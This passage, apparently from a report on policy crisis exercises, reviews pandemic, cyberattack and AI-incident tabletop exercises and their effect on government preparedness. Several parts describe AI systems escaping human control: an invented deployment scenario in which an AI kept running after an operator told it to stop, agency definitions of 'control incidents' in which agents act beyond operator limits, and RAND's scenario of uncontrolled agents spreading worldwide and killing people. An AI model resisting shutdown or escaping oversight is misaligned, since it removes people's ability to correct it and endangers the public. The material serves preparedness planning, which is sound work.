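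According to *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), AI tools are good at keeping a character's emails in one voice, drafting variants of an inject and spotting gaps in a scenario. They are less suited to decisions that require an understanding of the participants and the purpose of the exercise. Once a scenario is complete, running it for another group takes little extra work.

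Adjudication means deciding what follows from the participants' moves, by rules, dice or a facilitator's judgment. The Day After format mostly does without it. RAND writes turn 2 in advance, so even players who order sweeping shutdowns are told that the AI agents have spread around the world. Because every group faces the same second crisis, the runs are easier to compare, but players don't find out whether their shutdowns would have helped. *Intelligence Rising* does have rules for the consequences of players' moves. If the rules or the facilitator's rulings seem arbitrary, players will argue with them or dismiss the outcome.

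As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players may start with a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as fast attribution, or receive a finished playbook to criticise. If groups with fast attribution still cannot agree on a response, that would be a reason to doubt that slow attribution was the earlier groups' main problem.

### From notes to follow-up

Note-takers need to know beforehand what to look for. RAND's note-takers record the capabilities that players ask for and those that the discussion only implies. This catches gaps that nobody names, but an analyst who expects a shortage of technical experts may take any hesitation as evidence of one. To check for this bias, a second analyst who did not attend could code the same notes independently. It also helps to report how often an idea came up. Smith and colleagues mention that players raised the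 need for secure communications in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, but wanted to shut down selected machines in all four.

In the debrief, participants tend to recommend too much. A long list of recommendations is easy to agree on because no one has to give anything up. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes training exercises in which people review invented products, such as an AI companion for families with children. They will readily adopt dozens of safeguards, so the facilitator makes them choose eight and justify the choice. The Australian guide sets a stricter limit of three priority issues and one to three actions that the organisation could make progress on in the next few months.

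Facilitators also need to keep the debrief from turning into blame. Officials who expect criticism will defend what they did, and the organiser will learn less about what was wrong with the plan. The Australian guide recommends that facilitators say at the start that the purpose is to find faults in systems and processes, not individuals.

Participants need an after-action report that lists their tasks, while outsiders want to know what happened and how far to trust it. One document seldom serves both well, and a careful public report takes time. CIGI let participants comment on a draft and published the result in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, which is a long time in AI. The Australian guide recommends a short summary of decisions, risks and agreed actions after the session. An organiser can send that first and write the full report later.

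### The deployment case in one morning

This constructed example applies the steps to the deployment case, with 16 players, a facilitator, a technical adviser and two note-takers. It uses the question about agreeing on an order and naming the law. The scenario starts from the same four assumptions as the earlier table of variants, including that no rival is close to AGI.

| Team | Players | What only this team knows |
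|---|---|---|
| Government | Prime minister, interior minister, technology minister, attorney general | Parliament cannot pass an emergency law before Tuesday |
| Company | Chief executive, head of safety, lawyer | In one internal test, the system carried on after an operator told it to stop |
| Rival firm | Chief executive, lobbyist | The firm is more than a year behind and would welcome a delay |
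| Foreign government | Ambassador, security adviser | Its intelligence service wants access to the system |
| Safety institute | Director, two engineers | Four staff are free this weekend, but a full examination takes two weeks |
| Press | Two reporters | An engineer at the company is willing to talk |

The players see the scenario for the first time that morning.

| Time | Time in the scenario | What happens | What the government must decide |
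|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | | The facilitator explains the assumptions, hears challenges and hands out the roles | |
| 9:20 | Friday, 5 p.m. | The company announces the release and takes questions | |
| 9:35 | Friday, 8 p.m. | Inject 1: the company offers the safety institute access for the weekend if its staff keep their findings secret until after the release | Accept, refuse or bargain |
| 10:15 | Saturday, 3 p.m. | Inject 2: news of the failed stop test gets out, and a reporter will publish it in two hours | Whether to postpone the release, for how long and under which law |
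| 10:55 | | Break | |
| 11:10 | Sunday, 6 p.m. | Inject 3: the foreign government asks for a 72-hour delay worldwide, and the company says that it will sue over any order | A final order or a decision not to issue one, signed by a named minister |
| 11:50 | Friday to Sunday | The government takes the three decisions again with one assumption changed | The same three decisions |
| 12:15 | | Debrief, until 1 p.m. | |

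Inject 2 has two versions. If the ministers negotiated on Friday for the institute to be allowed to report to them, its engineers repeat the failed test and bring them the result before the reporter calls. If not, the ministers hear of it from the reporter. The technical adviser decides what four engineers could establish in the time available. The facilitator treats an order as lawful only if the attorney general can name a law and explain how it applies. The players learn both rules before they start.

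Suppose the ministers win the institute's right to report, order a 72-hour postponement on Saturday and confirm it on Sunday. The company can then release the system at 9 a.m. on Thursday. For the replay, the facilitator drops the assumption that no rival is close. A company based in the foreign government's country will now release a similar system on Wednesday.

The decision on Friday stays the same, because the ministers still need to know what the institute finds. On Saturday they disagree about the postponement. The technology minister no longer supports it, because it would let a foreign system reach customers a day earlier without showing whether anyone can switch that system off. The interior minister still wants it because the public has consented to neither system, but she now needs the foreign government to hold back its own company. By Sunday, the ministers have turned the request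 for a worldwide delay into a proposed deal, in which they keep their order in force if the foreign government stops the release on Wednesday.

Other players might decide differently. But if several groups followed this pattern, the organiser could conclude that the institute's right to report is worth arranging in either version, and that a power to postpone would do much less without an agreement between the two governments.

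In the debrief, the facilitator asks:

- What did you believe on Friday evening that turned out to be wrong, and what would have changed your mind?
- Did anyone ask the company whether the system had ever failed to stop?
- When the ministers disagreed, was it about the facts or about what they wanted?
- Who would have drafted the order on a real Saturday, and under which law?
- What could the government have arranged a year earlier that would have made this weekend easier?
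- Which three of those things will you start on, who will do each one, and by when?

The organiser sends the answers to the last question to all the players within a week. Three months later, the organiser asks the people named in them what they have done.

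## Pandemic exercises and what followed them

Health authorities practised for a pandemic many times before COVID-19, and many of them recorded what they learned. The pandemic then tested the same ministries and hospitals, so investigators can compare what an exercise revealed with what officials did about it. Britain's record is unusually full because its public inquiry could compel testimony and documents. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Baroness Hallett, concluded in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had not learned enough from its exercises.

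An exercise can fail to change policy in three ways. The organisers may never ask the question that turns out to matter, they may find a gap that nobody closes, or officials may have a plan and not use it. All three happened in Britain in the years around Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza exercise.

### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran Cygnus for the Department of Health over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, including officials from 13 government departments, health service managers, staff from six prisons and members of eight local resilience forums, the partnerships of public services that plan for emergencies. They worked from their usual offices by email and telephone and prepared four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would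 affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it was not yet available.

*Annex B* (2020), Public Health England's report on the exercise, lists 22 lessons. It concludes that Britain had a sound command structure, but that its plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. The 2011 national strategy came with at least eight other documents and referred to some plans and organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care providers could support them. Some participants were using plans that their organisations had only just written and had not had time to train anyone to use, so some of the problems may reflect poor training rather than bad plans.

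### What the exercises left out

By week seven the virus was everywhere, so participants had no chance to try to stop it. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. In October 2020 the government said that it had not designed Cygnus to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission (parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament, 2020). That is a fair defence of Cygnus, since no exercise can cover everything, but it does not explain why no other exercise covered these questions.

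One exercise came close. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials in London held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during its outbreak the year before, and debated whether Britain should order people to isolate or only advise it. Alice covered containment of a small outbreak, while Cygnus covered a national catastrophe caused by influenza. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

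Organisers had also raised the subject earlier, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. One group drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment, and another, in Northern Ireland, called for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread.

An exercise on a company that deploys AGI alone would have the same defect as Cygnus if it began after the company had released its system. Players could practise dealing with the consequences, but they would not find out whether the government could have delayed the release.

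### Lessons that nobody owned

Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, but the health department did not assign them to anyone. Officials never completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

Cygnus received more attention at first. In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussing pandemic influenza asked officials to describe different kinds of pandemic in detail and consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month but left both requests out of its work plan. The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations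 for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Four months later, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 and acted on each. Both statements can be true, because officials can act on a recommendation without finishing the work, but the second is misleading on its own. Yellowhammer does not fully explain the delay. The board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018, and Hallett concluded that it would have finished late anyway. She also expected officials to face several emergencies at once in future. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that British plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time.

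Secrecy made it harder for anyone outside to notice. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another body went to court, and learned of Alice only in 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

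After Cygnus, officials did draft a pandemic bill, which the government later adapted for its emergency COVID-19 legislation, and they made some progress on planning for excess deaths. An exercise in March 2015 showed that the four hospitals designated for Ebola could manage one patient but would struggle with several at a time. Shortly afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infections, with four new centres for airborne diseases. However, the centres had only eight beds between them, and the Ebola epidemic then under way in West Africa may have persuaded officials more than the exercise did.

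### The plan that ministers abandoned

When COVID-19 reached Britain, the government had a pandemic strategy but, in Hallett's words, "virtually abandoned" it. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that officials had improvised lockdown, with no guidelines on when to use it.

The officials' own plan was poor. It assumed that a pandemic virus would spread whatever anyone did, and it concentrated on managing the sick and the dead. Hancock called it "woefully inadequate". Public Health England had suggested reviewing the plan after Cygnus, and officials noted in November 2018 and again a year later that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. Ministers ended up with a plan they could not use, largely because nobody had acted on the exercise's findings.

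In a comparable American case, staff of the National Security Council wrote a playbook for dangerous new infections in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic. When Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it, an official replied that it was dated and that later policies had replaced it. Patrick Vallance, Britain's former chief scientific adviser, suggested to the inquiry that such documents should carry an expiry date. An expiry date would also suit the AI playbooks that RAND's players asked for, since AI changes much faster than influenza planning does.

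### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion in 2019. According to City of Chicago (2019), it consisted of a tabletop exercise for HHS staff in January, a session for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a four-day exercise in August. IEM, a contractor that supplied invented case data, reports in *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise* that 12 states took part. The scenario was a pandemic of H7N9, a bird influenza that had begun to spread from person to person. The organisers assumed that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die.

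Players found that HHS lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead the response, and they were unsure how it should divide the work with FEMA. American manufacturers could not produce enough protective equipment. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) describes some successes. Federal officials used a conference line to agree on public messages after some technical trouble, and state press officers found their own calls useful.

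HHS's final version, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month American doctors confirmed their first case of COVID-19. The five months after the exercise were too short to build mask factories, so it would be unfair to treat Crimson Contagion like Cygnus, whose findings officials had for more than three years. But officials could have settled the division of work on paper in that time. In March 2020, the White House moved the lead from HHS to FEMA in the middle of the response.

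### Did the exercises predict COVID-19?

People who say that these exercises predicted the pandemic usually mean Event 201, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen people from business, government and public health acted as an advisory board responding to a new coronavirus that had spread from pigs to people in Brazil. In the scenario, the virus killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers then urged companies and governments to plan together, for instance on medical stockpiles, trade and false information. They published their recommendations in January 2020, too late for anyone to act on them before the pandemic.

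The exercise used the right family of virus and took place only weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. But the organisers had not claimed to know when a pandemic would come, and in January 2020 they said publicly that the exercise was not a forecast. The scenario's death toll was also about nine times the official COVID-19 count, although that count is probably far too low. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion used the wrong virus. Anyone who picks the best fit in hindsight from two decades of exercises will find an impressive match, as Admiral Nimitz could after a war that many people had gamed in advance.

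The exercises were better at identifying weaknesses. Participants repeatedly ran short of protective equipment, hospital capacity and social care places, and these shortages did not depend much on the virus. But it is easy to predict that a country would struggle in a severe pandemic. The exercises were least useful for anticipating what governments would do. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, told the inquiry that as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for asking the entire population to stay at home for months.

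### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter is harder to judge, because the attack it described never came and the government spent heavily on preparing for one. Four American organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, held the exercise on 22 and 23 June 2001. The players acted as the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, as himself. In the script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the council meets to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border and learns of 20 confirmed cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected cases in three states. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine. The governor wants to promise all 3.5 million people in his state a dose within 72 hours, which would use more than a quarter of the national stock.

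By the thirteenth day of the scenario, the players faced 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Vaccine was running out, and federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the epidemic. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* adds that the disease had reached 25 states and 15 other countries. A month after the exercise, Nunn told Congress that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

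According to a briefing slide shown to the players, one smallpox patient had historically infected 13 to 20 other people. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* in 2001, estimated only 3.5 to 6 for a modern population, and Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the average in past outbreaks was usually below two. The difference grows with each round of infection. If 50 patients each infect 13 people, and each of those infects 13 more, the second round adds 8,450 cases, compared with 800 if each patient infects four.

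Neither end of the range is obviously right. In many past outbreaks, most people had some immunity from vaccination and health workers isolated the sick, so those averages may be too low for an attack today. Very high figures tend to come from outbreaks that spread before doctors recognised the disease, sometimes inside a hospital. The choice of figure affects what a government should buy. If smallpox spreads slowly, health workers can trace and vaccinate each patient's contacts, which takes relatively few doses. If each patient infects 13 people, the tracers may fall behind, and the case for vaccinating whole cities, or even vaccinating people before any attack, is stronger.

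After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and about 500,000 health workers. People with influence over these decisions had learned about Dark Winter. Randall Larsen, who helped run the exercise, later described briefing Vice President Dick Cheney nine days after September 11. The script had also linked smallpox to a confrontation with Iraq, and by late 2002 the administration was preparing to invade Iraq.

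But the government had other reasons to act. The anthrax letters killed five people and showed that someone could obtain and use a biological weapon. The script also mentions an existing contract for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine, so officials had decided to expand the stockpile before the exercise.

Vaccinating health workers in advance looks like a worse use of money than stockpiling vaccine. Only about 40,000 got the vaccine, some developed heart inflammation, and investigators found no smallpox weapons in Iraq. The players in Dark Winter had heard that perhaps one vaccinated person in 5,000 would have a serious complication. At that rate, the full programme would have seriously harmed about 100 health workers to guard against an attack whose probability nobody knew. The stockpile is easier to defend, because stored vaccine harms nobody and would be useful whether smallpox spread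 quickly or slowly. In 2022, the government used a newer vaccine from its smallpox preparations against mpox, a related disease.

Dark Winter probably strengthened the case for both policies, but nobody can say by how much. The organisers could have learned more about their own influence by giving a second group the lower transmission rate. If that group had also demanded vaccine for everyone, the dispute over the rate would have mattered less.

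### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's next national pandemic exercise, corrected some of the faults of Cygnus. It took place on three days in September and October 2025 and involved thousands of people from all four nations. In a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister described the scenario as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so participants had to respond before the disease had spread everywhere.

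Seventeen local resilience forums had prepared with a tabletop exercise called Solaris, compared with the eight that played in Cygnus. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that the Solaris participants mentioned inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources in their feedback, which organisers planned to use in designing Pegasus.

The government has published little about the results. ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026) reports that the government released a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, drawing on early findings, and promised the full report for winter 2026. National Health Executive lists measures including a draft bill for all kinds of pandemic, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals. Hallett had described most of the gaps behind these measures in 2024, so it is hard to tell what Pegasus added.

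Hallett had also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and a plan naming who will do what within six. Asked in a parliamentary question about the three-month limit, health minister Ashley Dalton replied that participants still had to practise recovery in 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Infectious Diseases*, 2025). That is a reason to delay the final report, but the government could have published its findings on containment before the recovery phase. By the time the report is due on the government's timetable, more than a year will have passed since the last of the three days, and some of the officials who took part will have changed jobs.

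### Without an unexercised Britain

Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared for COVID-19 if officials had carried out the lessons of past exercises. She may well be right, but those lessons concern stockpiles, testing and quarantine, which a government could have arranged without holding an exercise. It is also impossible to observe how Britain would have handled the same virus without Cygnus.

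Comparisons with other countries are weak evidence of whether exercises work. South Korea and Taiwan found and isolated early cases of COVID-19 quickly, but they had learned from real outbreaks of MERS and SARS. According to a summary in Mediafax's *Anchetă*, Hallett wrote in a later report that Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared than Britain and had significantly lower death rates in the first six months. But these countries also differed from Britain in their borders, hospitals and politics, and the comparison does not cover how often each had practised.

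The record casts doubt on the belief that holding an exercise and writing a report will make a country better prepared. Cygnus was large, ministers took part, and its main finding was clear, yet most of its lessons had not been fully implemented when the pandemic arrived. The evidence that exercises do any good is weaker. Even the pandemic bill, the clearest product of Cygnus, built on earlier work by the health department, which had already identified many of the legal changes needed. The exercise may have prompted officials to write the bill without showing them that they needed it.

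A researcher could make a somewhat fairer comparison by looking at how the eight local resilience forums that took part in Cygnus coped in 2020 and how the other 34 did. But six of the eight had already practised their influenza plans since 2014, so they may have been better prepared to begin with.

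## Cyberattack exercises and what they changed

Most participants in Britain's pandemic exercises came from public bodies. But private companies own most of the systems involved in a cyberattack or an AI crisis, and employ most of the people who understand them. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, puts the private share of US critical infrastructure (power, water, food and other essential services) at 80%.

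Investigators may also need a long time to find out who is responsible. In February 1998, while the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins, codenamed Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. Cyberattacks can cross borders almost immediately, as WannaCry did.

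The comparison fits the attack case better than the deployment case, in which nobody has broken into anything. It is imperfect even for the attack case, because ordinary cyberattacks are always launched by someone, even if that person is never identified, whereas the agents in the attack case may not be acting on anyone's behalf.

### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, attacked the Defense Department's own computers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. According to declassified slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, the priority targets included the National Military Command Center and the Pacific, Space and Transportation Commands. Using only commonly available hacking tools, the attackers got into computer systems, changed and removed data, interrupted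 email and disrupted telephone service. They only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in nine cities.

On 10 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1997) addressed a memo about the exercise to civilian agencies, including the State Department, the FBI, FEMA and the Department of Transportation. According to the slides, military and civilian networks depended heavily on each other, and the national arrangements for making decisions and coordinating a response were unresponsive.

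The military then created a task force to defend its networks, and the task force later became part of US Cyber Command. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, describes the task force as a response to Eligible Receiver, but elsewhere credits both Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* says Eligible Receiver also prompted the Defense Department to appoint a chief information officer, but a 1996 law already required federal departments to have one.

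Advisers had already given much the same warning in writing. In 1996, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, described the military's growing dependence on its networks as part of "a recipe for a national security disaster". The board noted that its studies had made similar recommendations three years in a row. RAND's discussion exercises had also covered the danger in 1995. Eligible Receiver made the warning harder to dismiss, because the department's own computers had failed against tools any hacker could get. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told E&E News that the exercise got the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

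Solar Sunrise, a real intrusion, came only eight months after the exercise, so nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to it rather than the exercise. The attention also did not settle everything, and the Defense Science Board's *Defensive Information Operations* (2001) was still assessing how far the department had carried out the 1996 recommendations.

### Discussion, simulation and live networks

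The Defense Department allowed attacks on its own networks, but few organisers would allow them on a power station's working computers. Most of the large standing exercises fall between a live attack and a tabletop discussion.

Cyber Storm is a cyberattack exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs every two years. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX Fact Sheet* (2024), players stay at their usual workplaces and communicate through their normal channels, but the attacks reach them as injects (scripted messages) and all the damage is simulated. Organisers can see whether a company calls the right agency, but not whether its network would have kept the intruders out. GridEx is a similar exercise for power companies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's electricity grid, has held it every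 two years since 2011.

Other exercises use a cyber range, a practice copy of a network, on which one team carries out real attacks and another tries to stop them. The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia has run Locked Shields this way almost every year since 2010, with national teams defending the systems of an invented country. The US National Guard's Cyber Shield also uses a range. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people from 44 US states and territories and 23 other countries spent two weeks in July defending electrical power systems. SC Media's *National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026) reports that the organisers added physical equipment to a range that simulated the power grid.

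In the attack case, a range exercise could show whether the water utility's engineers can lock the agents out and restart the pumps. But range exercises take a lot of work to run. Cyber Shield took more than a year to plan and needed 300 support staff. They also test technicians rather than ministers, so officials would still need a discussion exercise to find out who may order a shutdown.

### Cyber Storm IX

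Congress requires CISA to run the Cyber Storm exercise, which it has held since 2006. The ninth edition lasted three days in April 2024. CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), counts more than 2,200 participants from over 100 private organisations, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 other countries. In the scenario, an invented group called the NS9 Snakes attacked mainly food and farming businesses by exploiting badly configured cloud accounts, which companies use to rent computing power and storage.

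Companies sent customer service staff, lawyers, press officers and senior managers as well as security specialists. Cloud providers supplied employees to answer customers' questions, but far fewer customers contacted them than the organisers expected. CISA takes this as a sign that companies are slow to contact their provider, but acknowledges that some had not discovered the attack by the end of the exercise and others may have managed without help.

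Many customers were surprised that a cloud provider can see so little of what they run on its computers. In the attack case, the vehicle companies might similarly assume that an AI developer can tell them what the agents have been doing.

Players who reported an attack to the government heard nothing back. Industry groups that collect warnings from their members said it was particularly frustrating to pass a member's information to federal officials and then be asked not to share it with other members. Participants from both companies and government thought much of the material officials treated as sensitive came from public or private sources and did not need lengthy vetting.

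Participants also did not understand who would do what. Under a presidential directive, CISA leads on helping the victims, the FBI on investigating the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence support. Most participants shared information with CISA but were unclear what the government would do with it. CISA and other agencies rated the attack "High". A group convened by the National Security Council thought an attack of this size should be rated "Severe", which is more serious, and recommended setting up a special body to coordinate the response. The exercise ran out of time before participants could see that body at work.

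Participants asked for a single place to report an attack. Companies have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but state governments also faced duplicate reporting. If an attack hit a state's tax and health departments, the state might have to report it separately to the US Treasury and the federal health department.

CISA says the exercise gave organisations a reason to update response plans written for computers on their own premises. Such changes are useful but harder for an outsider to check than the creation of a military task force.

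### The first federal exercise on AI security incidents

In June 2024, two months after Cyber Storm IX, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, ran the four-hour session at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts took part, from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. CISA's list does not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, although it mentions unnamed "other leading technology firms".

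The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. An executive from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, described it as "the compromise of a critical AI system". Participants worked through what they would tell one another and how they would coordinate their response. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* adds that the organisers wanted to see how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolds in stages.

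Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that the agency also had the more basic task of establishing a shared vocabulary with companies new to the field. He explained that an incident might endanger an AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. CISA's press release the next day quotes many participants praising the exercise but reports no findings.

CISA had decided beforehand that the exercise should produce a playbook for cooperation between government and industry after an AI security incident. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, hosted a second exercise later that year, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft of the playbook. CISA had promised to publish it by the end of 2024 but published it in January 2025. The agency used repetition more purposefully than the British officials who left the actions from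 Exercise Alice unassigned, because participants in the second exercise could find faults in what CISA had written after the first.

### What became of the playbook

CISA promised regular updates when it released the playbook. In September 2025, its web page on the exercises still listed only the original two and described the playbook as forthcoming. The outdated page is only weak evidence that CISA had neglected the playbook itself, but newer federal guidance has come in a separate document.

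On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, from what they call control incidents. In a control incident, the source is an AI agent that has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The agencies do not count actions as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into them with hidden instructions.

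This fills a gap in an approach built around attacks on AI systems, but the distinction would be hard to apply on the first night of the attack case. Investigators could not say whether it was a control incident until they knew whether anybody was directing the agents. The answer affects whom a company should tell. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share information on control incidents with specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. Those centres may be better equipped to understand a misbehaving agent, but players in Cyber Storm IX had asked for one place to report, and an AI developer may now have three places. The first agency to receive a report could remedy this simply by passing it to the other two.

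MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that CISA was preparing tabletop exercises that infrastructure operators could use to assess their own ability to isolate compromised systems and restore essential services. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, announced them on 13 October 2026 without giving a launch date. They could be useful in the attack case because the water utility has to get its pumps working again no matter who is responsible for the attack. They are less suited to testing whether the utility, the vehicle companies and the government would share what they know.

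### When the same findings return

The complaints from Cyber Storm IX in 2024 resemble those from Eligible Receiver in 1997. The Joint Chiefs considered national coordination unresponsive in 1997, and in 2024 many of the people who depended on it did not understand how it worked. Similar problems came up in May 2026 at a NIST workshop of more than 400 people on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed coordinated information-sharing and the need for contracts to spell out what AI suppliers must do after an incident, and that they proposed tabletop exercises on failures of AI agents. These events differed too much to show that nothing had improved, but they suggest that exercises had not solved the problem.

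Some findings recur because people change jobs. CISA found that organisations in every sector struggled with weak points such as inexperienced help-desk staff. New employees need practice however well their predecessors did, so it makes sense to repeat the exercises. Eric Goldstein, a CISA official, told Inside Cybersecurity (*CISA cyber leader highlights info-sharing takeaways from Cyber Storm exercise*, 2024) that Cyber Storm builds relationships, practices and "muscle memories", which are hard to acquire from a single event. However, his agency runs the exercise, and a fair test would compare returning players with newcomers.

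Practice helps much less when a company's lawyer advises against reporting an attack. Participants in Cyber Storm IX said they had clear reasons not to report, including legal liability and damage to their reputation, and no clear reward for reporting. Congress had passed a law in 2022 to make infrastructure companies report serious incidents, but the detailed rules were not yet in force in April 2024, so CISA left them out of the exercise. Without such a duty, another Cyber Storm would probably produce the same finding. Unclear authority also has to be settled by someone with the power to do so. If ministers could not name a law to act under in the deployment case, they would learn little from repeating the exercise until they had found one or asked Parliament to pass one.

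Information-sharing may also have improved in ways that the exercises cannot detect. Each Cyber Storm has a new scenario and focuses on a chosen sector, which lets more industries practise but makes editions harder to compare. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* proposes that partners agree beforehand on what counts as success, record how long each decision takes, make someone responsible for each correction, and test whether it worked. CISA could begin with the coordinating body that players never saw at work in 2024, by timing how long that body takes to tell a company under attack who will help.

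## Exercises on AI incidents that kill people

The organisers of Cyber Storm IX invented a culprit, the NS9 Snakes. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, nobody is directing the attack, but the players learn this only in the second turn. Until then, they have to advise the president without knowing whether they face a state, a terrorist group or a piece of software.

### Robot Insurgency

Beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, using its two-turn Day After format. Turn 1 is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries. The players discuss who might be responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another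 attack.

Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their first advice and make new recommendations.

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were the only players in one run. The other three runs had only six officials among 39 players. Analysts may reason about a president's options much as officials would, but they have less experience of what a department can carry out in a week. Still, when Smith and colleagues report that something came up in all four runs, it probably doesn't reflect the habits of a single profession, because the groups included one entirely of officials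 and one with nine junior analysts.

In turn 2 of every run, the players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over a wide area. They also wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food supply and health care, because the originals might be beyond repair. A pulse weapon could also destroy unshielded backups. Many players thought that an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far, and that the useful work had to happen before the crisis.

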